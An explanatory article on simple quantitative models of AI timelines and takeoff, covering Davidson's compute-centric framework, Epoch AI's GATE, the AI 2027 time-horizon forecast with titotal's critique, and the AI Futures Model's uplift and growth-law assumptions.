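# Simple quantitative models of AI timelines and takeoff, and their critics

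## What the models forecast and how they are built

Simple quantitative models of AI timelines and takeoff forecast when AI will reach a given level of ability and how fast it will improve after that. A few research groups built the best-known ones, and several have a website where anyone can change the inputs and see how the forecast dates change.

Economists would call these stylized models. Each consists of a few equations that keep the forces its maker thinks matter most and leave out the rest. How much to leave out is a judgement call. A bigger model can follow the world more closely, but it can also fit noise, and fewer people can see why it gives its answer. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), one of the more elaborate, has 33 parameters, which are numbers that someone has to supply before the model will run. Thomas Kwa of METR, a research organisation that measures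 what AI systems can do, cut the same basic design down to eight parameters in about 15 hours of work for *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026). He thought the bigger model's conclusions mostly held in the smaller one.

### Timelines and takeoff

A timelines forecast gives a date, or a spread of dates, by which AI will be able to do some stated thing. A takeoff forecast gives the time AI will take to get from one level of ability to a much higher one. The two are logically separate, so a forecaster can expect advanced AI to arrive late but take off suddenly. In practice, shorter timelines tend to go with faster takeoffs. Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, found that if advanced AI is easy to build, it arrives sooner and takeoff is also faster.

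Authors define takeoff differently, so comparing their figures requires checking which period each one covers. Davidson measures the years from AI that could automate 20% of cognitive tasks to AI that could automate all of them. Kwa's takeoff starts close to where Davidson's ends, when AI can do all of AI research without human help, and continues to superintelligence and beyond. For the later period from human-level AI to superintelligence, Davidson's best guess is less than a year.

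### The quantities in the models

Most of these models measure progress in effective compute. Compute is the number of arithmetic operations a developer uses to train an AI system, and effective compute is that number multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms, since better algorithms get the same result from fewer operations. In Davidson's example, one operation with 2025 software does the work of ten with 2020 software, so a 2025 training run counts for ten times its raw compute. Kwa assumes that compute grows 2.6-fold a year and that software efficiency was improving fivefold a year in January 2026, so effective compute was growing about thirteenfold a year. Combining the two factors into a single number is convenient but crude. Davidson notes that the framework doesn't separately account for training data, which developers also need.

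Time horizon measures ability more directly. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* as the length of task that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, where length is the time a skilled human takes. They assembled 170 tasks, mostly in software, and timed professionals on most of them. The shortest, such as picking the script file out of a list of four, took seconds, while one of the longer ones, speeding up a program for testing financial trades, took eight hours. They then ran each AI system on the tasks several times, fitted a curve of its success rate against task length, and found the length at which the curve crosses 50%. OpenAI's o3 model had a 50% horizon of about 110 minutes. Horizons at an 80% success rate were four to six times shorter. Progress since then has been quick, and Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues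 (2026) report in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure.

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a human two hours. The AI usually finishes the tasks it can do several times faster. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and a model may be much more reliable on some than on others. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, with a horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, succeeded every time on about a third of tasks of roughly that length, failed every time on another third, and was inconsistent on the rest. Horizons also depend on the type of task. METR (2026) reported horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for work that requires looking at a screen and operating a computer.

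Uplift is the factor by which AI assistance speeds up a particular kind of work, and the number means little unless that work is specified. If AI tools let engineers write code twice as fast, coding uplift is 2. AI research as a whole speeds up by less than that, because researchers still have to choose experiments and wait for computers to run them. This is why *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) treats a 1.7-fold acceleration of overall AI progress as much more significant than employees becoming 1.7 times as productive.

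Modellers use the semi-endogenous growth model from economics to relate research effort to progress. In this model, each further step takes more effort than the one before, roughly because people find the easy ideas first. A team of fixed size therefore improves its algorithms by a smaller percentage each year, and keeping the percentage steady requires an ever larger team. This seriously slows progress as long as the researchers are human. Once AI systems do some of the research, the team's effective size can grow as computing power increases and algorithms improve. The main question about takeoff is then whether this growth is enough to overcome the rising difficulty of research.

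Nobody knows the right inputs, so most of the modellers run a Monte Carlo simulation. They give each uncertain input a probability distribution, then repeatedly draw a random value from each distribution and run the model. The result is a range of outcomes with percentiles. Davidson's range for takeoff runs from 0.8 years at the 10th percentile to 12.5 years at the 90th.

### Who built them, and to answer what

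Tom Davidson published the compute-centric model in June 2023 for the funder Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. It extends an earlier framework, Bio Anchors, which estimated the computation needed for human-level AI partly by comparison with biology. Davidson's model estimates the length of takeoff, defined as the number of years between AI that could "readily" automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, and AI that could readily automate 100%. "Readily" means that organisations would find it profitable to rearrange their work around the AI and could do so within a year if they made it a priority. There must also be enough computing power to run as many copies as the work requires. The main output is a table of percentiles for the length of takeoff, but the model also produces a date for full automation and paths for hardware, software and world output.

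Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI, published *GATE* (Growth and AI Transition Endogenous model) in March 2025. It models how much people will invest in AI, which work AI will automate, and how that will affect economic growth. One module turns investment into effective compute, another turns effective compute into automated tasks, and the third calculates economic output and how much of it is reinvested in AI. The model assumes that a single planner makes all investment decisions with the aim of raising the public's long-run consumption. Users choose the assumptions and get curves for output, investment and automation. Epoch AI's documentation describes these as conditional forecasts, not as its own view of the future. One reason is that, under the default settings, the planner immediately puts 20% of world output, nearly $20 trillion a year, into AI development. Epoch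 AI calls this unrealistic and attributes it to simplifications such as the assumption that AI can replace human labour at every task without robots or other equipment.

The next model first appeared in a research supplement to *AI 2027*, a detailed story by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) about how a fictional company might reach superhuman AI in 2027. By their account, almost a million people visited the website within weeks. In the supplement, *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) worked with the forecasting company FutureSearch to estimate when the leading AI company would have a superhuman coder (SC) for internal use. A company has an SC if, with 5% of its computing budget, it could run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent would on average finish coding tasks 30 times faster than the company's best engineer. The definition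 does not require the agents to decide which experiments are worth running.

Lifland and Jurkovic estimated their dates with two methods. The first extends METR's trend in time horizons. The second starts from the date when AI systems max out RE-Bench, a benchmark of AI research tasks, then adds the time needed to close the remaining gaps between that benchmark and real work, such as handling large codebases or working without ready-made tests. The output is a median date and an 80% range for each forecaster. Each forecaster also gave an "all-things-considered" forecast, adjusted for factors the models leave out, such as geopolitics.

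In June 2025 titotal, a pseudonymous computational physicist, published a long critique of this timelines model, based on its write-up and code. The critique covers both of the model's methods but not the AI 2027 story or the separate takeoff forecast.

In December 2025 the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, replaced its timelines model with the AI Futures Model, which covers both timelines and takeoff. The model gives probability distributions for a series of milestones. The first is the Automated Coder (AC), an AI that can replace an AI company's whole coding staff. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) describes this as the point where the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR) meets the same test for research as a whole, and superintelligence is a later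 milestone. The group has kept revising the model, with large updates in August and November 2026.

### One calculation behind all of them

In outline, each model has a threshold, a growth rate, a feedback loop and uncertain inputs. If a milestone needs 10,000 times today's effective compute, and effective compute grows tenfold a year, the milestone is four years away.

Now suppose AI automates some of the research, which doubles the pace of growth in effective compute halfway to the threshold. Halfway here means a hundredfold increase, because the calculation counts in factors of ten. The first two factors of ten still take two years. Effective compute then grows by two factors of ten a year, so the remaining two take one year, and the total falls from four years to three.

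The inputs are guesses. If the threshold could be anywhere from 1,000 to 100,000 times today's level, and annual growth anywhere from fivefold to twentyfold, then even without feedback the forecast time to reach the threshold ranges from 2.3 to 7.2 years. A Monte Carlo simulation samples many combinations of these inputs to estimate how likely different times within that range are.

Davidson did the same calculation before turning to the full model. His best guess was that going from 20% to 100% automation would take four orders of magnitude more effective compute. Human investment alone would add about half an order of magnitude a year, so the transition would take eight years. Modelling investment more carefully, with more bottlenecks, raised this to about twelve years. Letting AI automate part of the research and of the wider economy then lowered it to about five.

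The four models fill in the parts differently:

| Model | Threshold | What grows towards it | Feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson | Effective compute to train AI that can do all cognitive tasks | Effective compute in the largest training run | AI speeds up software and hardware research and raises world output |
| *GATE* | Effective compute for full automation | Effective compute for training and running AI | Automation raises output, and part of it goes back into AI |
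| AI 2027 timelines model, Lifland and Jurkovic | A time horizon, or a list of gaps to close after RE-Bench | Time horizon, or months of progress at the 2024 pace | AI assistance speeds up progress on the way to the SC |
| AI Futures Model, AI Futures Project | Effective compute for the AC, at first inferred from time horizons | Effective compute | AI automates coding, then the choice and reading of experiments |

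The same basic design can use other units. In their August 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues offered a simpler model that uses coding uplift instead of effective compute and has no feedback loop. Kokotajlo's median inputs were an uplift of 2 at the time, an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder, and a doubling every five months in the amount by which uplift exceeds 1. That excess has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes a little over four doublings, or about 21 months. With a doubling time of three and a half months, which Lifland and colleagues derived from surveys of staff at the AI company Anthropic, it takes about 15 months.

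## Setting a threshold and extrapolating to it

### Compute thresholds

Davidson's model and *GATE* both place full automation at some level of effective training compute. That level is hard to estimate because nobody has trained an AI that can do all cognitive work. Both models follow the approach of Bio Anchors, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020. According to *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a retrospective on AI 2027 co-author Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, Cotra took a weighted average of five intuitively plausible figures. Some started from the computing capacity of a human brain. Another counted the computation in all animal brains over the whole of evolution, since evolution produced human intelligence. Cotra also varied how far ahead the AI would have to plan, from seconds to years. Longer planning raises the estimate because an AI that waits longer to learn whether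 it succeeded needs more computation for each lesson.

Cotra's threshold is an average of estimates from different analogies, and those estimates lie many orders of magnitude apart. GPT-3, the leading model of 2020, took about 10²³ operations to train, and the threshold was roughly twelve orders of magnitude higher. No AI has yet reached it, so nobody can say whether it was right.

So far the assumed growth rate has been a bigger problem for these forecasts than the threshold. Cotra and Davidson assumed that effective compute would grow about 3.6-fold a year. In 2025 John Crox compared this with Epoch AI's data and found growth of 10.7-fold. Growing by twelve orders of magnitude takes about 22 years at the slower rate and less than 12 at the faster one. Most of the error came from algorithms, which Cotra expected to improve by about 30% a year but which became three times as efficient each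 year. She had relied mainly on one study of image recognition and had acknowledged that this was the part she had researched least. When Crox put Epoch AI's figures into Davidson's model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030. By contrast, dropping all but the most plausible anchor barely changes the Bio Anchors forecast.

### AI 2027's time horizon method

A time horizon threshold is closer to the work the AI is supposed to take over. Lifland and Jurkovic started from 15 minutes, the 80% horizon of Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet in early 2025, and estimated the horizon a superhuman coder would need. Jurkovic's median was 1.5 months of working time and Lifland's was ten years, which is about 80 times longer (a working month is about 160 hours and a working year is 2,000).

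Lifland thought an AI that can fairly consistently complete real six-month projects should be able to automate large coding projects. He then converted those six months into a horizon on METR's tasks, which he expected to be longer because the tasks come with clearer feedback than most real projects. The people METR timed were also competent but not the best in the world, and they were often new to the code. In METR's own code repositories, for example, they took 5 to 18 times longer to fix problems than people who already knew the code. To allow for all this, Lifland raised the threshold twentyfold to 10 years, with an 80% range from one month to 1,200 years. Jurkovic pointed out that the human testers scored a horizon of only about 90 minutes on METR's suite, so an AI with a one-month horizon might already automate much of AI research with a little help.

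The next input is the doubling time. METR had found that horizons doubled every seven months over 2019–2025 but every three and a half months from 2024 onward, though the, faster estimate used only a few data points. Lifland and Jurkovic settled on 4.5 months, with an 80% range of 2.5 to 9 months.

Lifland and Jurkovic were unsure whether the doubling time would stay the same. Lifland gave 45% to exponential growth, in which it stays the same, and 45% to superexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. Jurkovic's figures were 50% and 40%. Both gave 10% to subexponential growth, in which each doubling takes 10% more time. The method then adds about four months for making the AI fast and cheap enough, subtracts about one month because companies have better models than the ones they have released, and applies a speedup for AI's help with research.

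The superexponential case has an exact formula, which titotal derived from the written description. Suppose the first doubling takes T₀ months and each later one takes a fraction *a* less time than the one before. The second doubling takes T₀(1 − a), the third takes T₀(1 − a)², and *n* doublings together take

t = T₀ × (1 − (1 − a)^n) / a

Solving this for *n* gives the number of doublings completed by time *t*. Multiplying the starting horizon H₀ by 2^n then gives the horizon:

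H(t) = H₀ × (1 − at/T₀)^(ln 2 / ln(1 − a))

With *a* at 0.1, the exponent is about −6.6. The bracket shrinks to zero as *t* approaches T₀/a, and because the exponent is negative, the horizon goes to infinity. This happens at 4.5/0.1, or 45 months, whatever the starting horizon. Past 45 months the formula gives no meaningful horizon, and when titotal used it to calculate the horizon in 2030, the result was a complex number.

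The table shows how long the three curves take, before any research speedup.

| Doublings from 15 minutes | Horizon reached, in working time | Each doubling 10% shorter | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% longer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.6 months | 29 months | 45 months | 72 months |
| 16 | 8 years | 37 months | 72 months | 162 months |
| 23 | 1,050 years | 41 months | 104 months | 358 months |

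Ten doublings roughly reach Jurkovic's threshold, and sixteen fall just short of Lifland's. Their disagreement shifts the forecast date by more than two years on the exponential curve but only about seven months on the superexponential one, where reaching a horizon of a thousand years takes only four months more. Anyone who accepts the superexponential curve can therefore be very unsure about the threshold and still get a fairly precise date.

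### The dispute over the curve

This is what titotal objected to most. "Superexponential" describes any curve that grows faster than an exponential, and Lifland and Jurkovic had picked one that must reach infinity within a few years. A Reddit user tested this by changing the starting horizon in the model's code from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely date for a superhuman coder was still in 2026, and the median was 2035. Starting at 15 nanoseconds adds about 36 doublings, but under the curve's formula they delay a ten-year horizon by only eight months.

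Lifland replied that the test shortens the starting horizon but leaves the first doubling time unchanged. He thinks the ease of a doubling depends on how capable the AI already is, so an AI with a much shorter horizon should start with a much longer doubling time. If the 10% rule is run backwards from 15 minutes, an AI at 15 nanoseconds has a first doubling time of about 16 years and needs about 160 years to reach 15 minutes. That seems a fair answer to the nanosecond test, but it doesn't support the 10% figure, which strongly affects when the horizon becomes infinite. That happens after 90 months with a 5% reduction and after 30 months with a 15% reduction.

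Lifland and Jurkovic's write-up gave several arguments for expecting the curve to bend upward, and titotal thought all of them weak. One was the recent speedup in METR's data, which could equally be a temporary blip or a new, faster exponential. Another was that companies had begun releasing models sooner after training them, but titotal showed that this supported the opposite conclusion. If older models waited seven months for release and newer ones wait one month, the models were finished further apart than their release dates suggest, so real progress was slower than it looked. Lifland and Jurkovic withdrew this argument and marked it as mistaken.

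The lasting argument is about the difficulty of long tasks. Lifland and Jurkovic suggested that going from one-month to two-month tasks is a smaller step for humans than going from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this, and doubted even more that it holds for language models, which learn from examples. The internet has plenty of tutorials for short tasks and very few for year-long ones. titotal suggested that an amateur can get through a one-week job by following tutorials and copying code, but that a one-year job needs someone with years of experience.

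Lifland has since developed the argument in a podcast interview, AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). He compared the step from one-minute to five-minute tasks with the step from 100-year to 500-year tasks. He argued that the first requires many separate bits of knowledge, while the second mostly requires getting better at planning, breaking up a problem and noticing mistakes. An AI that improves at these skills gets better at every stage of every long project. He admitted that he had trouble making this argument formally sound.

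He also argues that horizon growth must become superexponential at some point if AI can beat the best humans at tasks of every length with a finite amount of effective compute. METR defines a task's length by how long it takes a human, so such an AI should succeed at almost all tasks and have an infinite horizon. titotal found infinite horizons implausible, and the original write-up had also been tentative about them, because METR scores an AI on its absolute success rate. An AI could outperform humans at every length and still fail more often as tasks get longer.

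Even if the endpoint argument is right, it doesn't establish when the curve bends upward. The curve could stay exponential up to a ten-year horizon and shoot upward only after that, too late to affect the forecast. Lifland suggested looking for success rates that fall more gradually with task length as AI systems get better at long tasks, but he told AXRP that this didn't seem to be happening yet.

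The data available in 2025 couldn't settle the matter. titotal fitted two curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable numbers. One was the superexponential formula, with a reduction of 8.4% per doubling. In the other, growth sped up steadily but never became infinite. They fitted the past about equally well, yet by 2030 one gave an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. titotal then drew six curves, endorsing none of them, to show how many stories a modeller could tell with the same data:

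| Curve | Reaches Jurkovic's 1.5 months | Reaches Lifland's 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Superexponential, each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's superexponential, with research speedups | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Steadily accelerating, never infinite | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
| Exponential at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
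| Levelling off at a 10-hour horizon | Never | Never |

Lifland and Kokotajlo said they liked this part of the critique, though they found titotal's steadily accelerating curve less plausible than their own.

By then Lifland had already changed the model. In his May 2025 version, growth had a 25% chance of being superexponential from the start and a 10% chance of being subexponential. In the remaining cases it started out exponential and became superexponential at a randomly drawn horizon. titotal couldn't see the reason for the delay, since the recent speedup isn't evidence for a curve that is still exponential today. Lifland answered that the case for easier doublings is much stronger at long horizons. He felt fairly sure that going from 100 years to 1,000 is easier than going from one day to ten, but much less sure that going from one week to ten weeks is.

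The delay can matter a lot in a single run. If the bend comes only at a one-month horizon, reaching a ten-year horizon takes about 65 months, close to the 73 months it takes under a pure exponential. Across all the runs, however, this change moved the median date for a superhuman coder by only five months. Together with the other changes in that version, it moved Lifland's median from August 2027 to February 2029.

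The case for 2027 depended in part on the assumed growth curve. Lifland and Kokotajlo said the updated models gave roughly a 25–40% chance of superhuman coders by the end of that year. Without any built-in superexponential growth, the chance would be significantly lower, though still above 10% for someone who accepted the rest of the model. The successor, the AI Futures Model, is sensitive to the same choice. One reader who set its December 2025 version to plain exponential growth got an Automated Coder only in 2042.

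Lifland has nevertheless become more confident that growth is superexponential, and told AXRP that he now puts the probability at about 90%. That covers a wide range of curves, including some where each doubling is only 1% easier than the last. At that rate, sixteen doublings would take 67 months instead of 72, which is hardly different from exponential growth. The newer model also measures the trend against effective compute instead of calendar time, because spending on chips and researchers can't keep growing at its present pace for many more years.

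### Horizons measured in 2026

METR (2026) revised its task suite in January. The new suite gave an estimated doubling time for horizons since 2023 of 131 days, compared with 165 days on the old one. Changing the tasks can therefore shift the estimate by a fifth, a large error to carry through ten or sixteen doublings. Even the new suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models couldn't do.

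In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a doubling time of about 3.6 months and 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models, on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. If 80% horizons are still four to six times shorter, as they were in 2025, the longest would be roughly 4.5 to 7 hours. Before accounting for research speedups, AI 2027's exponential curve gives about 5 hours for that date and its superexponential curve about 11. The superexponential curve also implies a doubling time of about two and a half months by now. The reported 3.6 months is very close to what METR had already found for 2024–2025.

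The comparison is rough because the tasks have changed. Still, the results look more like a fast exponential than a curve that has been bending by 10% per doubling since early 2025, though they don't rule out a bend that starts later. They do rule out the two fastest of titotal's six curves, which had horizons passing 1.5 months by mid-2026.

The bend may also come earlier for some kinds of work. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* puts software tasks with easily checked results well into the superexponential range already. An AI can keep testing and fixing its work on such tasks, so poor judgement matters less.

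Everyday research is harder to check, and horizons there seem to be much shorter. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared METR-style horizons, estimated from an index of AI ability, with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Lifland had allowed for only a twentyfold gap of this kind when he raised his threshold from six months to ten years. If the gap stayed at 33-fold, closing it would take five doublings, or about a year and a half at the latest pace. But Naam found that the gap was widening, because OpenAI's internal horizon grew much more slowly between June and October than the projections did.

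### Coding uplift and revenue

In their August 2026 update, Lifland and colleagues conceded that they didn't know which time horizon corresponds to an Automated Coder, or whether any finite one does. They added two other ways to set the threshold and now prefer coding uplift.

With Kokotajlo's median inputs, the simple uplift model puts the Automated Coder about 21 months away, in May 2028. The threshold is a smaller problem here than with time horizons. Raising it from Kokotajlo's uplift of 20 to the 32 required in the full AI Futures Model adds less than four months.

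Present uplift is harder to estimate. A METR study found an uplift of between 1.04 and 1.2, but METR thought this was too low because developers who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff, surveyed in April 2026, gave an average estimate of 4. The calculation reaches the threshold in 33 months if present uplift is 1.2, and in 13 months if it is 4.

The doubling time relies on the same surveys. Staff estimates rose from 1.25 to 4 in seven months, so the excess over 1 grew twelvefold, doubling about every two months. Lifland and colleagues lengthened this to three and a half months because one Anthropic model, Mythos Preview, was above the company's usual trend. They think the staff probably overestimate their uplift, but a constant bias would affect the doubling time less than the level. Kokotajlo lengthened it to five months, partly in deference to colleagues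 who thought growth was slower.

The revenue method relates the leading AI developer's annual revenue to Epoch AI's index of AI ability. Revenue has grown tenfold for every 15 points on the index, which is about a year's progress at the current rate. The forecaster extends that relationship and guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first built an Automated Coder. Revenue is easy to observe, but it also depends on profit margins and on how much computing power a company gives to customers. Lifland and colleagues expect revenue growth to slow and use a median of five- to sevenfold a year.

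Extrapolating time horizons, uplift and revenue gave Kokotajlo similar dates for the Automated Coder, which made him somewhat more confident. He had guessed the inputs before anyone calculated the dates, which counts in his favour. But he chose all of them himself, based on a single view of AI progress, and Lifland and colleagues acknowledge that they may have leaned subconsciously towards what they already believed. The agreement would be stronger evidence if a different person had supplied the inputs for each method.

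## Modelling how AI speeds up AI research

AI already gives researchers some help, and past trends include the effect of that help. To forecast the effect of the extra help that better AI will give, a model needs a rule for how much faster algorithms improve when more research goes into them.

### The growth law

Most of the models take this rule from the semi-endogenous growth model, which the economist Charles Jones introduced in 1995. In Epoch AI's notation, S is software efficiency, the number of effective operations a developer gets from each actual one, and I is yearly investment in software research:

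growth rate of S = θ × S^(−φ) × I^λ

The constant θ makes the formula match today's growth. The exponent λ allows for researchers duplicating some of each other's work. If λ is 1, doubling investment doubles growth, and if it is lower, growth less than doubles. The exponent φ sets how strongly returns diminish, so the larger it is, the more growth slows as software improves.

The ratio λ/φ is called the returns to research. If investment grows at a steady rate, software efficiency ends up growing λ/φ times as fast. Davidson fitted the law to past data, using an estimate of spending growth that he called shaky, and got a ratio of 1.25 for software. For hardware it was about 5. If λ is 1, a ratio of 1.25 means φ is 0.8, so once software efficiency has doubled, a team on the same budget improves it 43% more slowly than before. The team would need 1.74 times the budget to keep up the old pace.

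Suppose AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips. When software efficiency doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so research input grows in proportion to S. The growth rate is then proportional to S^(λ−φ), and each doubling takes 2^(φ−λ) times as long as the one before. Doublings get faster if λ is greater than φ, that is, if the returns to research are above 1. With Davidson's figures, each doubling takes 13% less time than the last. If the returns are below 1, doublings get slower and progress fades unless someone adds more chips.

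This calculation assumes that twice as many AI researchers can do twice as much research without any more computing power for their experiments. Davidson thought that after full automation, each doubling would more likely than not come faster than the last, but he listed obstacles that could prevent this, including long training runs and experiments that need a lot of computing power. Software must also reach a limit eventually. *GATE* models this by multiplying the growth rate by a factor that falls to zero as S approaches a maximum.

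### Davidson's loop

Davidson's model moves forward in small time steps. In each step, it calculates the effective compute of the largest training run by multiplying software efficiency, the computation a dollar buys and the money spent on the run. Effective compute determines the share of tasks AI can do. The more tasks AI can do, the more it adds to software research, hardware research and world output. Research improves software and chips according to the growth law, and higher output pays for a bigger training run, so the next step begins with more effective compute.

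Davidson estimated that AI able to do all cognitive tasks would need four orders of magnitude more effective compute than AI able to do 20% of them, but he considered anything from one to eight plausible. He based this partly on language models. GPT-3 took about 300 times as much training computation as GPT-2, and he guessed that two more jumps of that size, or about five orders of magnitude, might cross the gap. Evidence from brains pointed to a smaller gap. People with 10% larger brains score about five IQ points higher, so a brain ten times larger might add 120 points. This extrapolation, which Davidson called heroic, suggests a gap of one or two orders of magnitude.

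Davidson also had to guess how people would respond. He assumes that investors "wake up" to AI's value once it can readily automate about 6% of tasks. The share of the world's AI chips used for the largest training run then triples every year up to a cap, while research budgets grow by 17% a year for hardware and 25% for software. He based the hardware figure partly on how fast American defence and space research grew after the Second World War.

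The contribution from AI has two parts. If AI takes over half the tasks in a research project, the human staff can put twice as much work into the other half, which doubles output. Developers can also run far more AI workers than there were people on the automated tasks. This helps less, because the remaining human tasks hold up the project. Davidson's best guess for the strength of this bottleneck allows at most another factor of four. The same calculation for other shares gives:

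| Share of tasks automated | Smallest boost to output | Largest boost, with unlimited AI workers |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.25-fold | 2-fold |
| 50% | 2-fold | 8-fold |
| 75% | 4-fold | 64-fold |

These boosts are immediate, and diminishing returns later reduce them. In a companion post, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, Davidson estimated that when AI can do 20% of the world's cognitive tasks, it will already be speeding up AI research by a factor of 1.3 to 1.8. The factor rises as AI takes over more of the work. In his simulations, automation shortens the crossing about 2.5-fold, from twelve years to five.

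The Monte Carlo simulation brings the median crossing time down to about three years. Part of the reduction comes from how the simulation chooses its inputs. It draws new values whenever a combination implies that AI could already automate more than 1% of the economy or 5% of AI research, which Davidson thought false in 2023. This lowers the median gap to 3.3 orders of magnitude and the time to cross it to about four years. The rest of the reduction comes from the chance that AI research is easier to automate than other work. In that case, AI has already taken over much of the research by the time it can do 20% of tasks in the economy.

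A wide gap slows takeoff, but it also makes full automation arrive sooner if the final threshold stays the same, because useful AI appears earlier and has more time to speed up AI research. With Davidson's central inputs, the model reaches full automation in 2044. Bio Anchors, which doesn't include this feedback, gives 2050 for a slightly easier milestone.

The loop depends heavily on a single scale that maps effective compute to the share of tasks automated. Davidson's comparison with brains treats intelligence as one quantity, though he acknowledged in the companion post that AI may be much better suited to some tasks than others. People may have automated more than 80% of the cognitive tasks of 1700, when most workers farmed, using methods that come nowhere near automating the rest. If AI reaches 20% of tasks in a similar way, the remaining tasks may need new methods or data that are hard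 to collect, and four more orders of magnitude of effective compute may not be enough.

Physical constraints may also limit the size of training runs. The *GATE* paper cites a 2024 analysis by Ege Erdil and David Schneider-Joseph, who found that delays in moving data could severely limit runs beyond about 10²⁸ to 10³¹ operations. Davidson's threshold is 10³⁶ operations with 2020 algorithms, so even a run of 10³¹ operations would need algorithms 100,000 times as efficient to reach it. Without extra help from AI, this improvement would take about ten years from 2020 if algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as they recently have. It would take more than forty years at the pace Davidson assumed, a doubling every two and a half years.

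### GATE's loop

*GATE* calculates how fast investment grows, which Davidson's model takes as an input. Its planner divides each year's world output among consumption, ordinary capital such as factories, and AI. The AI money buys chips or pays for hardware and software research. Better software improves every chip already installed, but better hardware only helps with new purchases. Chips also wear out or become obsolete at about 30% a year, and the cost of expanding the stock rises steeply with the speed of expansion.

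The planner then splits the resulting effective compute between training AI and running it. Training determines which tasks AI can do. *GATE* uses Davidson's gap here, so automation starts to rise at a certain level of training compute and grows by the same amount with each further tenfold increase in compute until it reaches 100%. Running the trained AI supplies "digital workers" for the automated tasks. Developers can partly substitute one use for the other, since running an AI with 10 to 100 times more compute per task improves it about as much as training it with ten times more.

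Human and digital workers produce output using capital and, optionally, fixed resources such as land. Tasks are complements, so a shortage of work on one limits the value of the others. The extra output gives the planner more to invest, and the loop starts again.

To choose how much to invest, the planner maximises the total over all future time of

e^(−(β−g)t) × (c^(1−η) − 1)/(1 − η)

Here c is consumption per person, β is the rate at which the planner discounts the future, g is population growth, and η sets how quickly extra consumption loses value as people get richer. In the default version, the planner knows exactly how much computation full automation will take. Workers worldwide earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do all their work would be worth a large part of that. The planner therefore has good reason to give up a lot of consumption now to reach full automation sooner.

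*AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025) reported that the default run called for $25 trillion of AI investment in 2025, about 50 times the $500 billion planned for OpenAI's Stargate data centres. In that run, world output grew by 23% in 2027, compared with a recent average of about 3% a year. Modelled growth could pass 20% with only 30% of tasks automated. Potlogea and Ho called these results far too aggressive to be plausible.

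They tried to make the model's predictions less extreme with three optional additions. The first reduces the investor's return on research, because competitors share the benefits. The second has investors expect a 50% chance that automation will stop at 30% of tasks, and the third prevents workers from moving out of automated jobs. With all three switched on, growth was still 12% when AI had automated 40% of tasks, and it exceeded 30% around full automation. The first two lowered initial AI investment from 24% of world output to about 15%, which is many times what investors were actually spending.

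Potlogea and Ho took this as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI, but said the model may also be wrong in ways investors can see. They couldn't identify the main cause of the discrepancy, which makes it weak evidence about how much anyone should spend. Epoch AI recommends using *GATE* to study the general dynamics of automation and considers its numbers much less reliable. The software that solves the model can make errors with some inputs, so Epoch AI advises users who get a strange result to change the inputs slightly and see whether it persists.

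*GATE* is less useful for studying a rapid takeoff driven by software alone. Its growth law treats money as the input to research, so AI speeds up AI research only by making the world richer. Potlogea and Ho note that software in the model could improve by several orders of magnitude in a year only if the whole economy grew at absurd rates, such as 1,000% a year. In Davidson's model, AI workers can speed up research directly, long before they have much effect on world output.

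### AI 2027's speedup, run backwards

AI 2027's timelines model has a much simpler feedback loop. Lifland and Jurkovic first calculated how many months of progress, at the 2024 pace, separated current AI from a superhuman coder. They then estimated how much AI was already speeding up algorithmic research and how much a superhuman coder would. In between, the code used the formula

speedup = m₀ × (m₁/m₀)^(p/P)

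where m₀ is the speedup at the start, m₁ is the speedup at the end, and p is the number of months of progress completed out of the P required. Lifland's median values were 1.1 and 8.5, which give 3.06 at the halfway point. The model averaged this with 1, since it assumed that AI doesn't make computing power grow faster, so overall progress at that point was about twice as fast as in 2024. The code repeated the calculation for each simulated day. Faster progress brought a higher speedup, which made the next day's progress faster still.

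titotal ran the calculation backwards, using Jurkovic's inputs. Anyone who trusts the formula for the next few years should expect it to give sensible values for the last few. It gave a speedup of about 0.6 for 2022, rising to about 1.1 at the start of the forecast. Jurkovic's own estimate was that the AI tools of 2022–2024 had made algorithmic progress only 3–30% faster than it would have been without them. A value of 0.6 would also mean that the AI of 2022 had slowed research down. titotal worked out that for the formula to give 1 in 2022 and 1.1 at the start, the speedup from a superhuman coder would have to be only 1.17.

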